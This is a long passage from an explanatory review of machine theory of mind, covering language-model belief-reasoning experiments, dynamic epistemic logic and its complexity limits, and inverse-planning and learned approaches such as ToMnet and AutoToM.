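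This is almost the opposite of the SimpleToM result, where models inferred what Mary believed but failed to use it. In both experiments, though, models did better once their context included a correct statement of the belief. The hide-and-seek result is less general than it sounds, because using the belief takes only one step. If the hider expects you to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so you look on the right.

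Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably improved play. Against the most sophisticated of the standard opponents, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 13.0 points per 50-round match as seeker, while the 3-billion version lost 4.9. GPT-oss-20B, playing as hider, won 48.4% of rounds with low reasoning effort and 47.7% with high effort.

The effects of prompting were just as unpredictable. When asked to predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own, GPT-5.4 scored nine more points a match as hider but showed no clear gain as seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed after losing ones. Some of these comparisons, including the one for Qwen2.5-32B, combine runs with different settings, so the exact differences matter less than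 the lack of consistent improvement.

Models can also learn to play better without understanding the opponent better. After training on good moves, Qwen2.5-7B went from losing an average of 13.5 points as seeker to gaining 2.3. But a similarly trained version still estimated opponents' beliefs less accurately than guessing the same value every time would have. In Sohail and colleagues' employee game, Gemini also earned more while predicting the employer badly.

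### Do better scores help users?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (May 2026) checked whether four techniques that had raised models' scores on standard theory-of-mind story tests also made GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B more useful in conversation. Two of the techniques change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the user's perspective, and two retrain the model.

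None of the techniques significantly improved the models' help with practical tasks such as maths, physics, writing code and editing documents. On one set of practical questions, GPT-4o answered 83.2% correctly without the techniques and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. This is only weak evidence of a gap between knowing and acting, because a student who asks for help with an equation mainly needs a model that can solve it. A better understanding of the student may have little effect on the answer.

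The techniques had more effect on conversations about emotional problems. On one set, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompting technique. Llama's results were mixed, and retraining it lowered its ratings for ethical conduct. Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem such as a job crisis with several versions of one model and rank the anonymous replies. People did not significantly prefer the improved versions, and their rankings hardly agreed with each other.

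These conversations come closer to spontaneous theory of mind than the other experiments do, because the users wanted help and did not ask the model what they were thinking. In one, a user mentioned taking photos at an art gallery. The ordinary model invited questions, while the improved ones guessed at what the user might want to know. But people barely noticed such differences. Both base models date from 2024, so the study can't show whether users would notice the improvement in newer ones. It does suggest that forecasters should not expect a helpful robot much sooner just because a company has trained a model to do better on a theory-of-mind test.

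### Planning, memory or other minds?

Models may understand people well enough but plan badly or lose track of what has happened. This would matter for forecasts, because planning and memory can improve without any progress on theory of mind. Slater and colleagues note that AI systems are already getting better at tasks with many steps. If poor planning causes the gap between what models infer about people and how they act, that gap should shrink as systems improve at such tasks.

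Some of Slater and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Both people and models did worse when a task combined several goals, and each extra goal cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks by more than half. But the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, are harder to explain this way. The reported statistics imply that it completed 88% of the tasks that involved only true beliefs, about the same share as people did, but only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. It could clearly move characters and objects around, but it could not stop someone from seeing something. Even this is not conclusive, because creating a false belief often takes more moves than creating a true one, which can be done by leaving everyone in the room to watch.

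SimpleToM and the word game separate the two explanations better, because each requires a single choice and gives the model everything it needs in a short text. Many models still failed, so problems with planning and memory can't be the whole explanation, at least for the mostly small models in those experiments.

In the hide-and-seek study, the researchers also tested GPT-5.4 after telling it exactly how the opponent updated its beliefs. It then calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly on 52 of 54 occasions, carrying its own results forward from round to round. So it could keep track of changing beliefs, but it had difficulty inferring them from behaviour when nobody had explained the opponent's rules.

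Saxena and colleagues found a different weakness using DynToM, a test about how people's mental states change over five scenes. They gave the models a correct table of what the characters believed, felt and intended in each scene. Even so, Qwen answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 22.0%, while GPT-oss, at 14.5%, did about as well as guessing. Although the models no longer had to infer or remember the mental states, they could not reliably say how one led to another. This looks more like a weakness in reasoning than in inferring mental states.

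A cleaner experiment would replace Olivia with a camera that photographs whatever room it is in. The model's goal would be to make the camera's latest picture of the laptop show it in the break room when the laptop is really in reception. The model would have to make the same moves in the same order, but the task wouldn't involve anyone's beliefs. Psychologists used the same idea when they tested three-year-olds with an outdated photograph. A model that fails with both Olivia and the camera probably has a planning problem, and forecasts of general AI agents would then be a reasonable guide to when it will improve. If it succeeds with the camera but fails with Olivia, those forecasts would be too optimistic.

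## Can beliefs about beliefs be written in logic and computed in reasonable time?

Before large language models, researchers wrote beliefs in logic so that a program could calculate who believes what. People can check such a program step by step, so they have less reason to suspect that it uses a shortcut. But the logic might be unable to express what people believe about each other's beliefs, or the calculation might take too long to be useful. Mathematicians have proved that the calculation is extremely hard in general, which could be a reason to expect a long wait for machine theory of mind.

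### Possible worlds

Logicians describe what someone believes by listing the situations she thinks she might be in, which they call possible worlds. A hotel guest who is unsure whether her key is in the desk or by the bed considers at least two worlds possible, one for each place. If she is sure it is in the desk, it is in the desk in every world she considers possible. In general, a person believes a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible.

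A model of a situation contains possible worlds, the facts that are true in each, and arrows for each person. Ann's arrows from a world lead to the worlds she would consider possible if that world were the real one. If none of her arrows from the real world lead back to it, she may believe something false. The same arrows can represent nested beliefs. Ann thinks Bob believes something if it is true in every world reached by following one of Ann's arrows from the real world and then one of Bob's.

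This kind of model describes a single moment. Dynamic epistemic logic, which dates from the late 1990s, also has models of events. An event model lists the events that might have happened, with arrows showing what each person thinks happened. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. A fixed rule combines the old situation with the event to produce the new one.

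### Sally and Anne, step by step

Bolander (2018), in *Seeing is Believing*, applies this logic to the Sally-Anne task, using a marble instead of a chocolate.

1. **The starting model.** Sally has put the marble in the basket and left the room. There is one world, w, in which the marble is in the basket. Sally and Anne each have an arrow from w to itself, so both correctly believe that the marble is in the basket.
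2. **The event.** There are two possible events. "Move" takes the marble from the basket to the box, and "nothing" changes no facts. Neither has a precondition. The real event is "move". Anne's arrow from "move" leads back to "move", because she knows what she is doing. Sally's arrow from "move" leads to "nothing", because she thinks nothing happened. From "nothing", both arrows lead back to "nothing".
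3. **The update.** The program pairs each world with each event that could occur in it. One world and two events give two new worlds. A person has an arrow from one new world to another if she had an arrow between the two old worlds and also has one between the two events. Sally had an arrow from w to w and has one from "move" to "nothing", so she gets an arrow from (w, move) to (w, nothing).

| New world | Where the marble is | Sally's arrow leads to | Anne's arrow leads to |
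|---|---|---|---|
| (w, move), the real world | Box | (w, nothing) | (w, move) |
| (w, nothing) | Basket | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

4. **The answer.** From the real world, Sally's only arrow leads to a world where the marble is in the basket. She therefore believes it is in the basket, although it is in the box.

The same two worlds also represent second-order beliefs. Anne's arrow stays in the real world, where Sally is mistaken, so Anne believes that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Following Sally's arrow and then Anne's leads to the basket, so Sally believes that Anne also thinks it is there.

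### What the simple version gets wrong

Bolander points out a serious flaw in this model. Sally's belief that nothing happened is built into the event, so even if she stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, the program's answer is still that she thinks it is in the basket. He fixes this by making the arrows depend on who can see whom. Sally's arrow from "move" leads to "move" if she can see Anne, and to "nothing" if she can't. He then needs only two general types of action, one in which someone changes a fact and one in which people start or stop watching each other.

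These two types also handle the second-order story in which a boy secretly watches through a window as his chocolate is moved. Bolander's final model of that story has three worlds and can be used to answer a third-order question with no extra work. His event models need only two possible events for a single action, however many people there are. The older kind needs 2^(n−1) + 1 for n people, which is 17 for five people and 513 for ten.

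However, the two types of action only record who sees whom, not which objects people see. In the story of Adu, for example, he comes home to find his flower in plain view on a suitcase instead of on the chest where he left it. If someone describes this story using only Bolander's two types of action, the program will wrongly conclude, as Claude did, that Adu still thinks the flower is on the chest.

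Adding an event in which Adu sees the flower causes another problem. It would also affect a hotel robot that tells a guest her key is by the bed when she is sure it is in the desk. The standard way to model a truthful announcement is to delete every world in which it is false, but here that deletes every world the guest considered possible. The model treats her as believing whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so when none are left, she believes everything, including contradictions.

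Bolander notes that revising false beliefs requires a different kind of model, called a plausibility model. These models rank worlds by how plausible each person finds them, so a guest who learns that she was wrong can fall back on a world she had thought less likely. The problem is therefore solvable, but the simple version of the logic fails at the robot's intended task.

### Finding a plan

A robot also has to decide what to do. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman collecting a parcel that contains a birthday present for her daughter. She wants to have the parcel and wants her husband to know that she has it, without her daughter finding out. A planning program takes the starting situation, the available actions and a goal like this one, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

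Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, showed that a program can always determine whether a plan exists if there is only one agent. With several agents the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can always finish with the right answer. A program that tries longer and longer sequences of actions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever.

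Computing beliefs about beliefs is difficult because the number of possible situations can be infinite. Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured. When the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows. The second general sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived. Each successful delivery adds one world to the model and one level to the nested knowledge, and this can go on forever.

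Planning can be decidable even with infinitely many situations, and Bolander and colleagues show that the generals' problem belongs to a decidable class. In some other classes, planning is undecidable because the growing models can imitate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Later work showed that planning remains undecidable under much tighter restrictions. *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander) proves this for two agents whose actions change beliefs but not physical facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves it even when the preconditions of those actions contain no beliefs about beliefs.

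| Agents | Actions | Can a program always tell whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows what she doesn't know | Any | Yes |
| Several | Preconditions and effects involve only physical facts, not beliefs | Yes |
| Several | No restrictions | No (Bolander and Andersen) |
| Two or more | Change only beliefs | No (Aucher and Bolander) |
| Two or more | Change only beliefs, and have no nested beliefs in their preconditions | No (Achilleos) |

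Even a simple robot's planning problem could fall into an undecidable class. The action "Tell the guest where her key is if she doesn't already know" has a precondition about a belief, though not a nested one. But the undecidability theorems concern plans of unlimited length, and a robot can limit its search to a few steps. With 20 possible actions, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps, and a computer can check them all if each check is quick. The robot would miss any plan that needs more than five steps.

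### Keeping track of beliefs

Even without planning, tracking what people believe can be hard. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) studied the problem of answering a question such as "Does Sally believe that the marble is in the basket?" given a starting situation and a sequence of events. A program can always answer eventually, but they proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

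PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of such a problem in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved this.

The calculation can take so long because the number of worlds may multiply with every event. With two possibilities at each step, there could be 1,024 times as many worlds after 10 steps and about a trillion times as many after 40. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the problem can be solved in a reasonable time if both the number of steps and the number of possibilities per step are small, but limiting only one is not enough.

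They also found that the problem is still intractable without beliefs about beliefs, even with only one agent and a question about a single first-order belief. They concluded that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change in general, not from anything specific to reasoning about other people.

Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, partly disagree. Van de Pol and colleagues had considered limiting seven features of the problem, such as the number of agents, in 128 possible combinations. Bolander and Lequen settled the 14 combinations that were still open and found only two of them tractable. They also point out that a simple question can require deeply nested reasoning, because the preconditions of earlier events may involve beliefs. The depth needed is at most the depth of the question plus the number of events times the length of the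 longest precondition. For a first-order question after ten events with preconditions of length three, the maximum is 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 levels.

They therefore suggest limiting how deeply the program reasons. They argue informally that this makes the problem tractable if the numbers of people and facts are also fixed. The program would get some questions wrong, but they don't necessarily see this as a fault, because a person who can't do second-order reasoning also fails second-order tasks.

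"Tractable" is a technical term here and doesn't guarantee a fast program. Bolander and Lequen's program merges worlds that look the same down to a given depth. With two people and one fact, they calculate that at most 32 worlds could remain at depth one and at most 2^69, about 600 billion billion, at depth two. Real models are usually much smaller, like the three-world model of the second-order chocolate story, but the mathematical guarantee would be of little use to an engineer.

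### Three hundred and twenty chains

The number of possible beliefs about beliefs also grows quickly. Suppose several people each have beliefs about where a key is, and about each other's beliefs. A chain such as "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann thinks the key is in the desk" is three levels deep. Chains in which someone appears twice in a row, such as "Ann thinks that Ann thinks", add little. Without them, there are n(n−1)^(k−1) chains of exactly k levels for n people, because there are n choices for the first person and n−1 for each person after that.

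| Depth | Chains with 5 people | Chains with 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 810 |
| 4 | 320 | 7,290 |

These figures are for a single fact, so with ten facts five people would have 3,200 chains at depth four. But a program doesn't have to store each chain separately. If all five people saw the key go into the desk together, the program can answer all 320 questions using a single world with five arrows leading back to itself. It needs more worlds only when people have seen different things.

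People don't seem to keep track of all these chains either. Van de Pol and colleagues cite several studies in which performance dropped sharply from the fourth level, and one that may contradict them. A robot that stopped at second-order beliefs would have to consider only 25 chains for five people and one fact, and could still handle most of the situations described so far.

### Does a hard calculation mean a long wait?

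Belief updating is called intractable because of its hardest cases, which a hotel robot may rarely meet. So even if theory of mind requires belief updating, machines may not have to wait for much more powerful computers. Van de Pol and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who needs a short route through many cities, a problem that is intractable in general but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. Everyday social situations may also have a structure that makes belief updating easy. Van de Pol and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people consider only a few changes and possibilities at once, but they note that nobody has established this.

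The argument would also apply to people, whose brains are finite too, yet a receptionist can help guests find their keys. Van de Pol and colleagues assume that people can only do what is tractable, so they take the result to mean that the unrestricted model covers much more than people actually do.

More powerful computers wouldn't help much in the hardest cases. If each event doubles the number of worlds, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more event in the same time. So if the argument worked, it would suggest that machines will never have theory of mind, rather than that they will have it later.

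Programs have been solving small false-belief problems for decades. Bolander lists six earlier systems and formal models, starting with CRIBB, a program from 2000 that could handle second-order beliefs. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that used this logic to reason about first-order and higher-order beliefs. A forecast that required only a correct answer to a Sally-Anne story, and let a person translate the story into logic, would have come true by the early 2000s.

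### Which events, and whose point of view?

Deciding what to put in the model is harder. Bolander and Andersen's 2011 version of the Sally-Anne story assumes everyone knows that Anne might move the marble while Sally is out. Sally then considers both places possible, so she doesn't know where the marble is. In Bolander's 2018 version, it doesn't occur to Sally that anything might have happened, so she is sure the marble is in the basket. Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers because the modeller made different assumptions about what Sally thinks could happen.

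A hotel robot would constantly have to choose which beliefs to consider. A guest may be certain that her key is still in the desk, or only suspect it because she knows that cleaners tidy the room. She may also have heard a drawer close while she was in the bathroom. If her husband is looking for the key too, the robot has to decide whether his beliefs matter and whether her beliefs about him matter. Van de Pol and colleagues quote the psychologist Ian Apperly, who worries that a person may have any number of beliefs, any of which could be relevant to what she does next.

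This makes the tractability results less reassuring, because they apply only when the model is already small. The robot may be confident and wrong if it leaves out the drawer closing, but including everything that might matter may make the calculation too large. Twelve separate yes-or-no doubts about who noticed what give 2^12, or 4,096, combinations, and the logic provides no way to choose among them.

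The logic also assumes that people reason perfectly. In a possible-worlds model, anyone who believes that checkout is at eleven and that it is now ten past eleven must also believe that checkout time has passed. A real guest might know both facts without putting them together. For this kind of reason, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether ordinary epistemic logic can model how real people think about each other's beliefs, and proposes a logic closer to the findings of cognitive science.

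In a talk, Bolander and Hansen (2020) listed what a robot would need to infer an adult's goal and take the adult's perspective when planning. They marked planning and perspective-taking as solved, and goal inference as only partly solved. The first two ratings are fair if "solved" means that suitable methods exist, but seem generous if it means that a robot could do these things in a real hotel.

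### Using language models to write the logic

Bolander eventually wants a program that can hear a story in ordinary language and translate it into logic by itself. In 2018 he wrote that this step still couldn't be fully automated. Language models are an obvious candidate for the translation, since they can read almost any story. A logic program can then do the calculation without losing track of the beliefs involved.

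Researchers have tried combining language models with symbolic logic. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions ToM-LM, in which a language model passes the reasoning to a separate symbolic program. *DEL-ToM* (2025) instead uses dynamic epistemic logic to make extra computation more effective while a language model is answering.

A logic program would help most where language models understand a situation but make mistakes working out what follows, as small models did on DynToM even with a correct table of the characters' mental states. Newer models may need less help with this step. In the hide-and-seek study, GPT-5.4's difficulty was inferring beliefs from behaviour, which a logic program can't do unless someone supplies the rules.

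Logic also wouldn't correct a misunderstanding of the story. If a language model mistakes the story of Adu's flower for an ordinary Sally-Anne story, it will probably leave out the moment when he sees the flower, and the logic program will then reason correctly to a wrong answer. Such mistakes would at least be easier to find. If a hotel robot wrongly told a guest that her key had moved, an engineer could check the list of events and might discover that the robot had recorded her as out of the room when she was standing by the window. A logic program's answer always follows from the events it was given, while a language model's answer doesn't always follow from the reasoning it writes out.

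## Can mental states be worked out from behaviour?

A logic program can calculate what a hotel guest believes after a series of events, given what she believed at the start and what she saw. A robot that meets her in the corridor lacks this information, so it has to infer what she wants and believes from what she does.

Mental states are hard to work out from behaviour because one action fits many combinations of belief and desire. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about her destination, or she may have just finished an errand the onlooker didn't know about, such as posting a letter. The paper calls the problem ill-posed because the evidence alone doesn't determine the answer. An observer also needs strong prior knowledge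 of what people tend to want and think.

### Planning in reverse

Planning means finding actions that should achieve a goal, given some beliefs. Inverse planning works backwards from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible. For each combination of goals and beliefs, a program calculates how likely the person would be to act as she did if she had them. It multiplies this by how likely the combination was beforehand, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence.

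Suppose tea is in the near kitchen cupboard and coffee is in the far one. A woman comes in, equally likely to want either. She has a 0.8 probability of being right about which drink is where, and otherwise has them swapped. She then has a 0.9 probability of going to the cupboard where she thinks her drink is. An observer sees her go to the near cupboard.

| She wants | Her belief | Probability beforehand | Chance of going to the near cupboard | Product | Probability afterwards |
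|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Right | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Tea | Swapped | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Coffee | Right | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Coffee | Swapped | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The probability that she wants tea is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The probability that she is right about the cupboards is 0.72 + 0.08, or 0.80. This is the same as before she moved, so the observer has learned something about her desire but nothing about her belief.

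The conclusion about her desire depends heavily on the assumption about her belief. If the observer assumes she is right half the time, the probability that she wants tea stays at 0.5, so her action gives no information about her desire. If the observer assumes she is right one time in five, the probability falls to 0.26, and the same walk becomes evidence that she wants coffee.

Watching her repeat the walk doesn't help much. If she wants the same drink every morning, never changes her belief and keeps going to the near cupboard, the probability that she wants tea rises to 0.79 on the second morning and then approaches 0.80. It can't go higher, because someone who wanted coffee and mistakenly thought it was in the near cupboard would make the same trips. It would be more informative if she opened the near cupboard, looked at the tea, shut the door and crossed to the far cupboard. We could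 then be almost certain that she wanted coffee and had been wrong about where it was.

### Mazes and food trucks

The 2009 study tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze containing three marked goals and rated how likely it was to be heading for each one. The best inverse-planning model assumed that the dot usually took an efficient route and occasionally changed its goal. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, but a simple rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. When another 16 people judged the dot's earlier goals after seeing more of its path, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

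The two methods differed mainly in a few cases designed to separate them. In one, the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap that would have been a short cut to goal B. Its next steps pointed equally towards A and B, but people still judged A more likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule doesn't use the earlier path, so it can't account for this preference.

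The 2009 models assumed that the dot knew where everything was, so they could infer goals but not false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, which used a scenario about food trucks. A student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck in the near parking space. He walks past it and round a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far space, then turns back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this concluded that his favourite was the Mexican truck, which wasn't there, and that he had expected to find it in the far space.

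The model reached the same conclusion. It assumed that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs sensibly, and weighs how much he likes each truck against the effort of walking. Across 73 scenarios, its inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student already knew where the trucks were had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs.

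These are good results, but they measure agreement with people rather than accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no actual favourite truck. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the triangle's path didn't fit the assumption of rationality, and real hotel guests sometimes move around without a clear purpose. A set of rules that linked movements directly to beliefs, using ten weights fitted to people's answers, predicted people's belief judgements about as well as the full model did (0.77), but it did worse on desires.

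A second experiment gives stronger support. People couldn't see which food cart was where and had to work it out from the path of someone who could see the carts. The carts' positions and opening hours allowed 24 possibilities. Baker and colleagues' model correlated at 0.91 with people's answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement rules. A hotel robot could use the same reasoning to learn about the building. If several guests walk up to the lift, stop and turn towards the stairs, the lift is probably out of order.

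### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The food-truck model works because Baker and colleagues built in assumptions about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer who sees only a person's behaviour could conclude without such assumptions. They describe the person in two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation according to what she wants. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases, forgetfulness and mistakes.

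Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. The woman in the kitchen may want tea and reason well, or want coffee and reliably do the opposite of what would get it, or want nothing and just walk to the near cupboard. Watching her in more kitchens wouldn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

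When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and showed that this doesn't solve the problem. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. They also showed that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about as simple. Under that explanation, a guest searching the desk is trying to avoid her key, so a robot trying to help her should hide it.

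They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is that human biases take a lot of describing. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

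The result rules out any method of reliably inferring what people want from only their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. It doesn't rule out predicting what they will do, which the observer in the proof can already do perfectly. Prediction may be enough for a robot that only has to keep out of a guest's way, but a robot that has to help her needs to know what she wants.

The result also doesn't rule out inferring desires with the help of assumptions, as in the kitchen example. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Like the complexity results for logic, the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so it is a poor reason to expect a long wait. A forecast should depend on how machines could get suitable assumptions and how often those assumptions would be wrong.

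### Shared assumptions and spoken words

People often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation. Developers can build some of these assumptions into a machine, for example that people usually take short routes and look for things where they last saw them.

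But people don't all make the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle and sometimes changed their minds. A robot that shares its makers' assumptions may therefore understand guests who resemble its makers but misread others without seeming any less certain.

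A fixed set of assumptions could still cover many unfamiliar situations. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes that people's shared theory of mind resembles a programming language, in which they combine a few basic operations, such as "thinks", "chooses" and "observes", to build a new model for each situation. In one example, Zoe goes to a bar hoping to meet Ali. If she finds him there, she infers that he probably works nearby and uses this to guess which bar he will choose the next day. The proposal makes the task look more manageable, because developers would need to supply only the language, but the machine would still have to build the right model for each situation.

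Language provides further evidence. Suppose the woman says "I need a coffee" as she walks to the near cupboard. Only the two coffee rows of the table remain possible, and the probability that she has mixed up the cupboards rises from 0.20 to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. Neither her words nor her walk alone would have shown that she was mistaken.

A system called CLIPS combines evidence from a person's words and actions. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), it uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to give a particular ambiguous instruction under each plan she might have. Speech is also behaviour, though, so the theorem still applies. The observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is a good assumption for a hotel guest asking about her key but a worse one for a patient who claims to have taken his medicine.

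### Learning the assumptions from examples

Machines might also learn the assumptions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network built at DeepMind and Google Brain that learns to predict other agents by watching many of them. ToMnet has no built-in rule that agents are rational. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, a second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

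The agents were simple programs that moved around a grid and collected coloured objects. After observing an agent take a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange object again, wherever it started. If the agent had just taken the nearest object, ToMnet's predictions about its preferences were less certain. ToMnet also sorted some of the agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed them on the right.

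In a version of the Sally-Anne task, the researchers sometimes swapped the objects when the agent was too far away to see. ToMnet passed because it had learned from examples that agents act on what they have seen, not on where things really are. This suggests that a machine can learn that agents may act on false beliefs without anyone programming in that assumption.

The assumptions ToMnet learned depended on its training examples. In an early experiment, a network that had watched 1,000 agents of one type predicted new agents of that type well, but did worse on other types. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the large amount of training data as one of ToMnet's limitations. Researchers can generate as many simulated grid agents as they need, but they can't do the same for hotel guests in unfamiliar moods and buildings. ToMnet partly avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann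 describe, because it can predict an agent's actions without determining what the agent wants. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a system that adapts ToMnet's design to predict the actions of teammates.

### A system that builds its own model

Language models have learned from an enormous number of descriptions of people, so they may have acquired many of the assumptions that inverse planning needs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, used one to replace the researcher who normally designs the model by hand. Given a story and a question, AutoToM works as follows:

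1. A language model picks out what happened and whose mind the question is about.
2. It proposes a small model containing only the mental states that seem necessary.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state and estimates how likely each one would make the observed events.
4. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier moment from the story and tries again.

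In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model left out her actions and gave a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM then added her goal and her action, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start making it from roses she thinks are damaged.

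Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, using GPT-4o as its language model. They compared it with GPT-4o alone and with a version for which people had specified the models.

| Test set | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with models specified by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short stories about moved objects) | 77.0% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| BigToM (everyday stories) | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
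| MMToM-QA (long episodes, video and text) | 44.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people, video and text) | 63.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

The comparison with the last column matters most. Earlier inverse planning needed a researcher to decide which beliefs and goals to consider, whereas AutoToM decided this itself and scored less than two points lower on average. That removes much of the obstacle for written questions. The gain over GPT-4o is less informative today, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer language models reason at length before answering.

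I also worry about how AutoToM chooses between models. It keeps or rejects a model according to how certain the model's answer is and how few mental states the model uses, but a certain answer isn't necessarily accurate. If the woman in the kitchen is right about the cupboards only half the time, the correct answer is that she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Because that answer is uncertain, AutoToM would tend to keep changing the model. Zhang and colleagues also report that it sometimes considers irrelevant possibilities, misjudges how likely similar explanations are, or misses a relevant mental state.

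*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) later applied the same idea to a person and a robot building something together, each seeing the target from a different side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each target she might have in mind, then compares the predictions with what she did. The robot chooses from a set of candidate targets, whereas a hotel guest could want almost anything.

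### Beliefs are harder to recover than desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues tested how well a neural network could infer mental states from movement. They simulated pedestrians who walked to 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that up to five of the places were closed. The network learned from walks labelled with the pedestrians' actual preferences and beliefs, then had to infer them for new walks from movement alone.

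The network learned preferences much better than beliefs. Its error on preferences fell by about two thirds during training. The score for false beliefs is high only if the network finds most of the places a pedestrian thinks are closed and seldom names others. This score peaked at 40.4% and ended at 33.3%. The network identified 76.1% of all the beliefs correctly, but a program that always answered "she thinks it's open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, since at least 19 of the 24 beliefs were that a place was open.

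In the kitchen example, a walk to a cupboard is evidence of what someone wants, but it may give no information about whether she is mistaken. In the simulation, a pedestrian who stops visiting a café may think it has closed, or may just have wanted other things that week. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble working out its opponent's beliefs in the hide-and-seek study.

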